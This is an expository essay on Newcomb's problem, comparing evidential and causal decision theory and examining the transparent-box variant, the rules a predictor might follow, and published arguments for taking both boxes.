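# Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and whether one can choose to be the kind of agent who is rewarded

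## Newcomb's problem and the two standard decision theories

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses given its beliefs and desires. A person may take only the first of two boxes, or both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put a million dollars in the first box only if it expects the person to leave the second. Two principles of choice that agree in almost every other case give opposite answers here, and philosophers still disagree about which to give up.

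The physicist William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought of the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from David Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and a friend of both men. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which started the debate in print.

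### The set-up

Nozick stated the problem compactly in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 instalment of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. A small box holds $1,000, and a large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor first studies the chooser. If it expects one-boxing, it puts the million in the large box. If it expects two-boxing, or expects the chooser to decide by a coin flip or some other random event, it leaves the large box empty. The chooser then decides, knowing these rules and knowing that the predictor has an excellent record, both with this chooser in other situations and with other people in this one.

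| | Large box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Large box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the large box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original problem, both boxes are closed. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put the $1,000 in plain view, as many writers do, because this makes the problem easier to explain without changing its structure. The transparent Newcomb problem does change the structure, because the chooser sees whether the large box contains the $1 million before deciding.

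### Dominance against expected return

One act dominates another when it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world, and the dominance principle is the rule that one should choose the dominating act. In the table, two-boxing dominates because taking the small box as well adds $1,000 whether or not the million is already in the large box.

The argument from expected return starts from the predictor's accurate record. If the chooser takes both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and left the large box empty, so the chooser gets only $1,000. A chooser who takes only the large box almost certainly gets a million dollars, because the predictor will have foreseen that choice too.

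People who accept the dominance argument expect to walk away with $1,000, and they still think it best to take both boxes. Nozick made this point in reply to the many *Scientific American* readers who mistook the argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Another reader, the physicist Mohan Kalelkar, questioned the premise that the contents are already settled. He suggested that the large box may be neither full nor empty until someone opens it, much as an electron in the two-slit experiment goes through neither slit in particular. Nozick answered by imagining that the far side of the box is glass and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. This does not seem to change the chooser's decision, and it makes Kalelkar's suggestion hard to accept.

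A more serious difficulty is that the dominance argument depends on how one divides the possible states of the world. Nozick set out the same payoffs in a second table, with one column for "the predictor is right" and one for "the predictor is wrong". In that table, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates.

The dominance principle needs some restriction, and Schmidtz and Wright use smoking to show why. If the two states are "I will get cancer" and "I will not get cancer", smoking dominates because it is pleasant in both. But if smoking causes cancer, this is a bad reason to smoke, because smoking helps determine which state occurs.

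Two restrictions on dominance reasoning would block the bad argument. The first allows such reasoning only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning which act someone chose would leave the probability of each state unchanged. The second allows it wherever the acts have no causal influence on the states. The choice between them rarely matters in ordinary life, since a correlation between what people do and what happens to them is usually a sign that one affects the other. It matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is strong evidence that the large box is empty but does not cause it to be empty. The first restriction therefore rules out the dominance argument for two-boxing, while the second permits it.

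Nozick considered the probabilistic restriction and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S, unlike T, carried a gene for a fatal disease that strikes in the mid-thirties, and people who inherit the gene also inherit a leaning toward scholarly life. The man slightly prefers being an academic to being a professional baseball player. He reasons that if he becomes an academic, he is probably the son of S and will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father is but cannot change that fact.

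Nozick conceded in a footnote to the 1969 article that the man's preference for the academic life is already evidence about his genes, as strong as the choice itself would be. Once he takes that into account, choosing baseball may give him no further reason for hope, in which case even someone who cares only about evidence would tell him to become an academic. Nozick also warned against settling a hard case by its likeness to an easy one, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the case of the two fathers might also be a reason to decide it differently.

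### Evidential and causal decision theory

The two standard theories of rational choice correspond to the two restrictions. Both rank acts by expected utility. The utility of an outcome o, written u(o), is a number representing how much the agent values it. For simplicity, each dollar is worth one unit here. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, so a one-in-ten chance of $500 is worth 50. The theories differ over which probability to use.

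Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, uses the probability of the outcome given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(o | A) u(o)

Here P(o | A) is the probability that the agent assigns to o on the supposition that she in fact does A, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. V(A) measures how good it would be to learn that one had done A, given all one's other evidence. According to EDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news. Jeffrey saw no difference between wanting the news that one has done an act and wanting to do it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a study of how lay people respond to the problem, quotes his explanation that the agent "makes the news".

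Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would bring the outcome about:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) u(o)

A □→ o means "if A were done, o would result". To evaluate it, the agent holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence, which in Newcomb's problem includes the contents of the boxes. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, distinguishes an act's "auspiciousness" (its value as news) from its "efficacy" (its value as a means) and holds that only efficacy should count when one chooses. A causal decision theorist can therefore agree that learning she had one-boxed would be good news and still take both boxes.

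### The opaque case at 99% accuracy

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the chooser goes on to perform. For EDT the sums are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing wins by $979,000. The predictor need not be nearly this good. At 90% accuracy, the figure that Schmidtz and Wright use, the values are $900,000 and $101,000. The two acts come out level only at 50.05%, a threshold that many of Gardner's correspondents worked out for themselves. (It shifts if a person's millionth dollar is worth less to them than their first.)

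For CDT, let p be the probability that the large box is full. The conditional "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true exactly when the large box is full, so its probability is p. The same goes for "if I took only the large box, I would get $1,000,000". Hence:

U(one-box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the $1 million is in the box. If p is 1%, one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; if p is 99%, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. The predictor's accuracy may affect how confident the chooser is that the money is there, but it doesn't change the difference in value between the two acts.

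Someone who is sure that she will take both boxes should put p, the probability that the large box is full, at 1%. Both theories then value two-boxing at $11,000, but they disagree about one-boxing, the act she is not going to perform. EDT values it at $990,000, because the large box is probably full if she one-boxes. CDT values it at $10,000, because p stays at 1% while she considers one-boxing.

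A predictor's "accuracy" can mean two different things, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The EDT calculation needs the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that the chooser one-boxes. A track record may instead give the share of the predictor's forecasts that come true, which can be a very different number. Suppose a predictor expects one-boxing from only 100 people in 10,000, and 99% of its forecasts of each kind come true. Then 99 of those 100 people one-box and find the million, while 1% of the remaining 9,900, another 99 people, one-box and find nothing. Only half of the one-boxers find a full box, so the value of one-boxing under EDT is $500,000, not the $990,000 that "right 99% of the time" might suggest. EDT still favors one-boxing, since two-boxing is worth only about $1,100 in this population.

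These sums are the basis of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Anyone who knows the rules can foresee that one-boxers will usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. According to the argument, a theory must be wrong about what is rational if its followers foreseeably end up poorer than people who ignore it. The notes to *Newcomb University*, a dialogue on decision theory, list several discussions of the argument, including David Lewis's from 1981 and Arif Ahmed's from 2018. Causal decision theorists reject the inference. The argument made EDT look like the theory of the people who get rich, but that reputation is hard to maintain when the boxes are transparent, because EDT then also favours taking both.

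### How opinion divides

Nozick put the problem to friends and students and found them split almost evenly, with each side thinking the other silly (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book on the subject). Of the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Thirteen correspondents thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed ways of cheating, and four argued that such a predictor could not exist. The letter writers were not a random sample, and they had just read the arguments for both sides.

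Professional philosophers, by contrast, lean slightly toward two boxes. The PhilPapers Survey of October and November 2020 drew complete responses from 1,785 philosophers, which *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports as 23% of the target population. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one, and 30.81% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The 48 respondents who work on decision theory were less divided, with 73% choosing two boxes and 21% choosing one.

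All of these figures, and those from experiments with lay people, concern the opaque version, so they don't indicate how many people would leave the small box behind if they could see the million.

The lay results also depend heavily on how experimenters describe the predictor. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews two earlier experiments. In 1979, 17 of 19 participants one-boxed, and in 1992, when the predictor was a computer program working from a database, 26 of 40 did. Some participants may have believed in backwards causation, thinking that choosing one box now could make the earlier prediction favourable. If so, they were answering a different question, on which CDT would also favour one-boxing. In the study's own first experiment, a majority one-boxed, but in its second, which did more to rule out backwards causation, a majority took both boxes. However, the study's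 two-boxers did not draw Joyce's distinction between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen, so they seem to have reached CDT's answer without one of the main ideas that causal decision theorists use to defend it.

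## The version with transparent boxes and what the predictor predicts

The transparent version goes back to one of the founding papers of causal decision theory, Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). The paper describes a subject who takes whatever is in the large box, finds out what it is, and then chooses whether to take the $1,000 from the small box as well. He knows what the predictor has done before he decides, although the boxes are not literally transparent.

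One can make the same change without boxes. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) adapts a story by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. A few days earlier, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it. In Greene's transparent variant, before you answer, the psychologist tells you whether he made the deposit.

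Many later writers use the version of the case in computer scientist Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher's predictor predicts what the chooser would do if she saw money in both boxes, and puts the million in the large box only if she would then leave the small one behind. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares credit the transparent problem to Drescher and use the same rule for filling the box.

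Greene warns that the philosophers David Gauthier, Derek Parfit and John Broome use "transparent" in a different sense, to describe an agent whom others can predict rather than boxes the agent can see into. The agent in Nozick's original problem is transparent in this sense, even though the large box is closed.

### Why the case is underspecified

In the opaque problem, the chooser sees the same thing whatever the predictor has done, so the predictor only has to predict whether she will take one box or two. Nozick's onlooker, who can see the contents through the glass, doesn't change this, because the chooser still can't see them.

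When the chooser can see the contents herself, she may find herself in either of two situations, and she may act differently in each. "She will one-box" is then an incomplete prediction, because it leaves out what she would be looking at. To describe her fully, the predictor needs her policy, a full plan that says what to do for each thing she might see. There are four:

- always one-box;
- one-box if full, two-box if empty;
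- two-box if full, one-box if empty;
- always two-box.

Someone could understandably treat the two situations differently. She might be willing to leave $1,000 behind when she is getting a million, but see no reason to do so when the large box is empty.

(The list omits policies that involve chance, such as tossing a coin on seeing the million. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, handle these by letting the agent observe a source of randomness before she chooses, so the coin becomes one more thing that she sees.)

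Statements of the problem don't always specify what happens to people with mixed policies, who would respond differently to a full box and an empty one. In the blog post *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the chooser to one-box no matter what she sees, and leaves it empty if it expects her to two-box "in either case". If "either" means "both", the post gives no rule for mixed policies. If it means "at least one", a chooser with a mixed policy finds the large box empty.

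### Four rules for filling the large box

Write π(full) for what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and π(empty) for what she would do on seeing it empty. A predictor that never makes mistakes could follow any of these rules:

1. **Full-box rule:** fill the large box if and only if π(full) = one-box.
2. **Empty-box rule:** fill it if and only if π(empty) = one-box.
3. **Both-cases rule:** fill it if and only if π(full) = one-box and π(empty) = one-box.
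4. **Actual-choice rule:** fill it if and only if π(c) = one-box, where c is whatever the box actually contains when the agent looks.

The table shows what each policy earns under each rule.

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule | Actual-choice rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
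| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | No correct prediction exists |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For each entry, the rule determines what goes into the large box, and the policy determines what the agent does when she sees it. Suppose an agent two-boxes if the large box is full and one-boxes if it is empty. Under the full-box rule, the predictor foresees that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the large box empty. She then takes only the empty box, leaves the $1,000 behind and gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor foresees that she would one-box if she saw an empty box, so it fills the box. She then sees the million and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. No other policy earns as much under any of the three conditional rules.

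An agent who always one-boxes gets $1,000,000 under every rule, and one who always two-boxes gets $1,000. Anyone who considers only these two kinds of agent will get the same answer whichever rule the predictor follows, which may be why the gap in the problem is easy to miss.

The rules also differ in what an agent must be willing to give up to get the million. Under the full-box rule, she must be willing to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that the large box is full. Under the empty-box rule, she must be willing to take only the large box when she sees that it is empty, and so leave with nothing. If it is full, she does better by taking both boxes. The both-cases rule requires both kinds of willingness, but if the predictor is perfect, an agent who has both will always find the large box full and will never have to leave with nothing.

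### The circle in the actual-choice rule

The actual-choice rule is the closest to the wording of the opaque problem, where the predictor forecasts what the agent will do. With transparent boxes, the rule is problematic because c, the contents of the box, appears on both sides of it. The contents depend on what the agent will do, which may itself depend on the contents.

No prediction can come true for an agent who two-boxes if the box is full and one-boxes if it is empty. If the predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box, she takes both. If it expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty, she takes only the empty box. She might do this out of spite, because she cares more about embarrassing the predictor than about the money. A perfect simulation of her brain wouldn't help, because the predictor has to show her either a full box or an empty one, and she will do the opposite of the prediction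 it implies. Alan Turing used a similar argument to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a reference website, uses this agent to show that a predictor cannot follow the actual-choice rule for every possible agent.

An agent who one-boxes if the box is full and two-boxes if it is empty causes the opposite difficulty, because either prediction about her will come true. If the predictor fills the box, she one-boxes as predicted, and if it leaves the box empty, she two-boxes as predicted. Whether she wins $1,000,000 or $1,000 depends entirely on which of these two equally accurate predictions the predictor makes, and the problem doesn't say how it chooses.

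One could keep the actual-choice rule by stipulating that the predictor refuses to play with anyone it can't predict. That deals with the spiteful agent, but it makes the predictor's record much less impressive, since anyone can avoid errors by declining the hard cases. It also doesn't settle what the predictor predicts for an agent about whom either prediction would be correct.

The three conditional rules avoid the circle because how an agent would respond to a full box doesn't depend on whether she will ever see one. Under the full-box rule, the predictor can build a model of her, show it a full box and watch what it does before putting anything in the real box. The predictor does the same with an empty box under the empty-box rule, and runs both tests under the both-cases rule.

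MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their graph of the transparent problem has an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the prediction before she decides. They treat a predictor that forecasts her decision separately from one that forecasts her "decision rule". The rule fixes how she will respond to each thing she might see, so in a problem with only one decision it amounts to her policy.

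The circle can also arise with opaque boxes, if a chooser lifts the large box and decides according to how heavy it feels. The predictor can again use a conditional rule, by predicting what such a chooser would do if the box felt heavy.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

With a perfect predictor, the full-box rule gives $1,000,000 both to someone who always one-boxes and to someone who one-boxes only if the large box is full. A small chance of error separates them. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the full-box rule with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Let q be the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. Before she looks, her expected winnings are:

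One-boxing if full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q

Two-boxing if full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the value of each policy. One-boxing if the large box is full and two-boxing if it is empty is worth the most, $990,010. Always one-boxing is worth $990,000, always two-boxing $11,000, and two-boxing if full but one-boxing if empty $10,010. The best policy is worth $10 more than always one-boxing because it collects $1,000 in the rare cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which also uses the full-box rule, an agent who sees an empty box because of such a mistake is free to take the $1,000, because her response to an empty box played no part in the prediction.

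These are averages over everything the agent might see. An agent who already sees the million knows which situation she is in, and both CDT and EDT advise her to take both boxes.

Allowing for error also makes it possible to two-box in front of a full box. If the predictor were certain to be right, a chooser who saw the million and considered taking both boxes would know that she could not do it. Arbital therefore specifies a predictor that could be wrong next time. Drescher considered a variation with a similar effect, in which the predictor has a fixed 99% chance of following the full-box rule and a 1% chance of doing the opposite.

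However, a conditional prediction is harder to check than an ordinary one. Under the full-box rule, the predictor forecasts what someone would do on seeing the million, so we can check the forecast only for people who see it. Suppose the predictor misjudges an agent who would have one-boxed and leaves her large box empty. She sensibly takes the $1,000, and a bystander cannot tell her from a two-boxer whom the predictor judged correctly.

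In Arbital's version, everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, and some of those who saw an empty box have been indignant. According to the entry, these people are probably wrong about what they would have done, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases that can be tested. This inference is weak without more information about how the predictor works. A very cautious predictor might fill the box only for people it was almost certain would one-box. Its record with full boxes would then be spotless, even if it had wrongly left the box empty for many people who would have one-boxed. Saying that the predictor is 99% accurate about both groups therefore assumes something about its methods that its visible record cannot establish.

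### The default rule

From here on, the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem follows the full-box rule unless otherwise stated. Yudkowsky and Soares, MacDermott and colleagues, and Arbital all use this rule. It has the advantages of giving every policy a definite payoff and making the million depend entirely on the disputed choice, which is what to do when the million is visible. Under the both-cases rule, someone might refuse to become a one-boxer only because she objects to leaving $1,000 beside an empty box, which is a separate issue.

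### What a visible box reveals

Unlike a closed box, a transparent one lets the chooser see, before she decides, what a very good forecaster expects her to do. This can be evidence about anything that will influence her choice. Arbital illustrates this with a stock-market example that it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota.

Suppose the chooser has until the end of the day to decide. She resolves to one-box if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, closes higher that day, and to two-box otherwise. She then sees the million in the large box. The predictor must have expected her to one-box, which means it expected the index to rise. She borrows as much as she can and buys short-term call options, contracts that pay off if prices go up. At the end of the day she checks the index and keeps to her plan.

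If the index was equally likely to rise or fall, and the predictor is right 99% of the time in either case, a full box means a rise is 99% likely. With enough borrowed money, that information could easily be worth more than the million in the box. But the plan works only for someone who will leave the $1,000 behind when the index rises. If she would take both boxes anyway, the predictor will foresee that, and she will learn nothing about the market from the box.

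An empty box is harder to use as a signal to buy put options, which pay off if prices fall. Under the full-box rule, the empty box reflects what the chooser would have done at the end of a day that began with a full one, and on that day she would have been buying calls. The empty box is therefore evidence about the real market only if her trades don't affect the index. She must also be confident that she would have adopted the same plan on seeing the million.

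Nozick's rule against choosing at random might block the scheme, if the predictor counts the day's share prices as random and leaves the large box empty. Without that rule, the predictor would have to forecast the stock market to stay accurate about this chooser, and that takes much more than a good understanding of people.

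## The case for taking both boxes

A chooser looks through the glass and sees $1,000,000 in the large box and $1,000 in the small one. She knows that taking both will give her $1,001,000 and that taking only the large box will give her $1,000,000. Neither act can alter what the predictor did before she arrived. People who recommend two-boxing think these facts are enough to show that she should take both.

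Ralph Wedgwood writes in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013) that "leaving money on the table is just foolish". He is discussing the opaque version, but the remark applies even more clearly to a chooser who can see the money. The title refers to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which Frodo wishes that the troubles of his age had not come in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that people can only decide what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood likewise distinguishes wishes from decisions. A chooser who finds the large box empty may wish it were full, but she can only decide what to take from the boxes in front of her.

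### What looking changes for CDT

With closed boxes, the expected value that causal decision theory (CDT) assigns to each choice depends on p, the chooser's probability that the large box is full. Seeing inside the box makes p either 1 or 0.

| Large box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Seen to be full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
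| Seen to be empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in every row. Ian Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) describes Viewcomb, a version in which the chooser may look into the large box before deciding. A causal decision theorist who looks learns how much she will get, but she takes both boxes whatever she sees, as she would have done without looking.

Greene describes the same result as the outcome of an imaginary experiment. To measure what an act causes, an experimenter varies only the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't affect. In the story of the psychologist and the bank deposit, the experimenter compares people who take the thousand-dollar bill with people who refuse it, keeping the deposit the same. Those who take it end up $1,000 richer than those who refuse, whether they know that the psychologist made the deposit or know that he didn't.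 Greene accepts this as a finding about acts, although he doubts that acts are the right thing to test.

### The friend who can see

Two-boxers also use a partly transparent box to argue for taking both boxes when you can't see inside the large one. Suppose the far side of the large box is glass, and a friend who wants you to have as much money as possible is standing behind it. He can't tell you what he sees, but he can advise you. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. So he will advise you to take both boxes whatever he sees, and you know this before he speaks.

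Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2007) gives a general argument for listening to such a friend. The friend starts with the same beliefs and values as you, then learns something he cannot pass on. Arntzenius says you should surely follow his advice, because he wants what you want and knows more. The same goes for your future self, if the only difference is that she has seen more evidence. A chooser who is about to look into the large box will be that better-informed adviser in a minute.

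The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defend a related rule, the principle of full information, which Greene quotes. If you lack some information but can infer that one option would seem best to you whatever the full information was, you should choose that option now. Someone who would two-box whether she saw a full box or an empty one should therefore two-box when she can't see inside.

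Greene points out that the principle is weaker than it looks, because it only requires a theory to give the same advice for closed and transparent boxes when the acts don't influence the missing facts. CDT meets this requirement by recommending two boxes in both versions, but a theory that recommended one box in both would also meet it. EDT fails because it recommends one box when the large box is closed and two when it is open. The principle is therefore an objection to EDT, but not to a person who would leave the $1,000 behind even with the million in view.

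A friend behind the glass who can see the million, and who cares only about how much money the chooser gets, is surely right to hope that she takes both boxes. If she defends taking only one, she is still in the awkward position of saying that he is right to hope for this and that she is right not to do it.

### An argument without dominance

The standard case for two-boxing relies on causal dominance, the principle that one should never choose an act if another would do better in every state one cannot influence. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells recommend two-boxing in *Why Take Both Boxes?* but think this principle is false.

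One of their counterexamples involves a white button and a black button. Each pays out the contents of a box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. The agent can press either button with either hand, and gets an extra $5 for using her right. A predictor that wants to frustrate her has already put the $100 in the box it expected her not to choose. It scanned only half of her brain, so it is 90% reliable about people who press with the right hand and 50% reliable about people who press with the left.

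Pressing a button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, wherever the money is. But people who use their right hand find the $100 only one time in ten and average $15, while those who use their left find it half the time and average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that a rational agent uses her left hand, even though that is causally dominated.

This sounds like a concession to one-boxers, who also choose a dominated act and end up with more money. Spencer and Wells think the cases differ in what the agent can know while she is deciding. In their terms, an act's *actual value* is the value of the outcome it would in fact produce. An agent has *stable access* to actual value if she can know that a particular act has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that she performs it.

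The agent with the buttons lacks stable access to actual value. Pressing a button with her left hand is never the best act, because pressing the same button with her right would pay $5 more. But if she settles on pressing a button with her right hand, her choice is a reason to think that the money is in the other box. The chooser in Newcomb's problem does have stable access, because if she supposes that she will two-box, she should expect an empty large box but still knows that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing would. Spencer and Wells argue that an agent with stable access to actual value is rationally required to maximise it, so the chooser in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes.

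A simple example of stable access is a choice among transparent boxes of money. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the chooser knows which act pays more but not how much either pays, whereas with a transparent box she knows both amounts. Decision theorists usually treat this as the easy case, in which she should take the larger amount, and develop their theories for cases where she doesn't know the amounts. So a one-boxer who can see the million is rejecting something more basic than causal decision theory (CDT). Neither Wedgwood nor Arntzenius accepts standard CDT, and Spencer and Wells reject its general rule, yet all of them recommend two-boxing.

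Arif Ahmed, who favours EDT and one-boxes when the large box is closed, suggested to Spencer and Wells a possible reply to their argument. Perhaps an agent ought ideally to maximise "e-actual value" rather than actual value. An act's e-actual value is the value she would expect it to have if she knew every fact about which her act gives her no evidence. When the box is closed, one-boxing is evidence that it is full, so its contents are not among those facts, and e-actual value favours one-boxing.

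Spencer and Wells find the proposal hard to believe. They imagine an agent choosing among two boxes and an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and a predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected her to avoid. If the $100 is in box A, there is an obvious sense in which she ought to take box A, but according to the proposal she ought to take the envelope.

Ahmed's proposal doesn't help a one-boxer who can see the million. She already knows what is in the box, so her act gives her no evidence about it. Two-boxing therefore also has the higher e-actual value, by $1,000.

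### Where the evidential link drops out

The same thing happens in the ordinary EDT calculation. With a closed box and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT uses these probabilities:

P(full | one-box) = 0.99

P(full | two-box) = 0.01

Once the chooser has seen that the box is full, this becomes part of her evidence, and each probability must take it into account:

P(full | one-box, and she has seen that it is full) = 1

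P(full | two-box, and she has seen that it is full) = 1

This is the step at which the evidential link drops out. The difference between 0.99 and 0.01 was the whole of EDT's case for one-boxing, and it has gone. The values are now:

V(one-box) = 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000

V(two-box) = 1 × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000

On seeing an empty box, both probabilities become 0, and the values are $0 and $1,000. EDT agrees with CDT in either case.

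Because the predictor is accurate, seeing the million is still evidence about what she will do. Suppose she began by thinking that she was equally likely to take one box or two on seeing the million. Now that she sees it, she should be 99% confident that she will take one. This doesn't change the values of the acts, because EDT evaluates each act by supposing that she performs it, however unlikely that is. If she then takes both boxes, she learns that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and she has $1,000 more than if she had taken one.

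(If she were certain that the predictor never errs, the probability of two-boxing in front of a full box would be zero. P(full | two-box, and she has seen that it is full) would then involve dividing by zero, and EDT would assign no value to two-boxing.)

In a similar calculation, Arntzenius assumes that the chooser is certain of what she sees. EDT's recommendation depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-50,000 chance that an empty box would look full to her. If she takes both boxes, that is evidence that the predictor left the large box empty and she misperceived it. The probability of this is about 0.2%, which lowers her expected payoff by nearly $2,000. The small box adds only $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

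Under EDT, taking one box and taking both have equal expected value when the chance of such an illusion is about one in 100,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the chooser thinks an illusion is less likely than that. CDT recommends taking both however likely she thinks an illusion is, because the small box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is real.

### A foreseeable change of mind

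EDT's change of advice is a problem for the theory because the chooser can foresee it. Arntzenius gives the example of Mary, who types her choice into a computer. An hour later, a game-master will read it and hand over the money. In the meantime, Mary sees what is in the boxes, when she is no longer sure what she typed.

Arntzenius replaces the million with $10 and the thousand with $1, and uses a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Before Mary types anything, EDT values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2. If she then sees the $10, EDT values one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $11. If she sees an empty box, the values become $0 and $1. So Mary types that she will take one box, even though she knows that, whatever she sees, within the hour she will hope she typed "both".

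This violates Arntzenius's principle of Weak Desire Reflection. Learning something new may change how much you want an option, but you shouldn't expect it, on average, to make you want the option more or less. Arntzenius used the example of the better-informed friend to argue for this principle.

EDT violates the principle because it relies on conditional probabilities, and the expected future value of a conditional probability can differ from its present value. Suppose Mary thinks the large box is equally likely to be full or empty. The probability that it is full, given that she one-boxes, is now 0.9. After she looks, it will be either 1 or 0, so its expected future value is 0.5. The unconditional probability that the box is full is 0.5 now, and its expected future value is also 0.5. CDT uses only the unconditional probability, so it favours two-boxing by $1 both before and after Mary looks.

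One might object that it makes no sense to evaluate an act Mary has already performed. Arntzenius answers that she still has beliefs and desires about what she typed, so the formula gives the act a value, even if that value is better understood as the value of news about the act.

### Paying not to look

A foreseeable change of mind can be expensive. In Viewcomb, the chooser may look into the large box for free or pay a fee to decide without looking. Suppose she follows EDT and knows that she will continue to. She will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees, but only the large box if she doesn't. At 99% accuracy, looking is worth $11,000 to her, and not looking is worth $990,000 minus the fee. Before the fee, these are the values EDT assigns to two-boxing and one-boxing in the opaque case.

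She should therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the box, or up to $799,000 at the 90% reliability that Wells uses. She isn't afraid that looking will mislead her or make her act rashly, since she knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and that EDT would judge that choice correct. But she would rather not take both, because doing so is bad news about what is in the box.

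Wells connects this with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to Good, if gathering more evidence costs next to nothing, it is always rational to do so before deciding. An agent who pays hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid free evidence is an exception to this rule.

The result depends on what the predictor predicts. In Viewcomb, it follows the actual-choice rule, forecasting only whether the chooser will end up taking one box or two. The circularity in that rule causes no trouble here, because a follower of EDT does the same thing whatever she sees. Under the full-box rule, the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the million, and she would take both boxes. It would almost certainly leave the large box empty whether or not she looked, so she would have no reason to pay to keep her eyes shut.

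Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University* satirizes the refusal to look. Professor Evidentia, a follower of EDT, prepares to shock her visitor, Ms. Neutra, with a stun gun in order to spare her as much pain as possible. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would do this. If it expected her to shock Neutra, it left Neutra alone. If it expected her to refrain, it made sure that Neutra received twenty shocks that same week, each as painful as one from the stun gun. The device is an excellent predictor, so Neutra's total is almost certainly one shock if Evidentia fires and twenty if she refrains.

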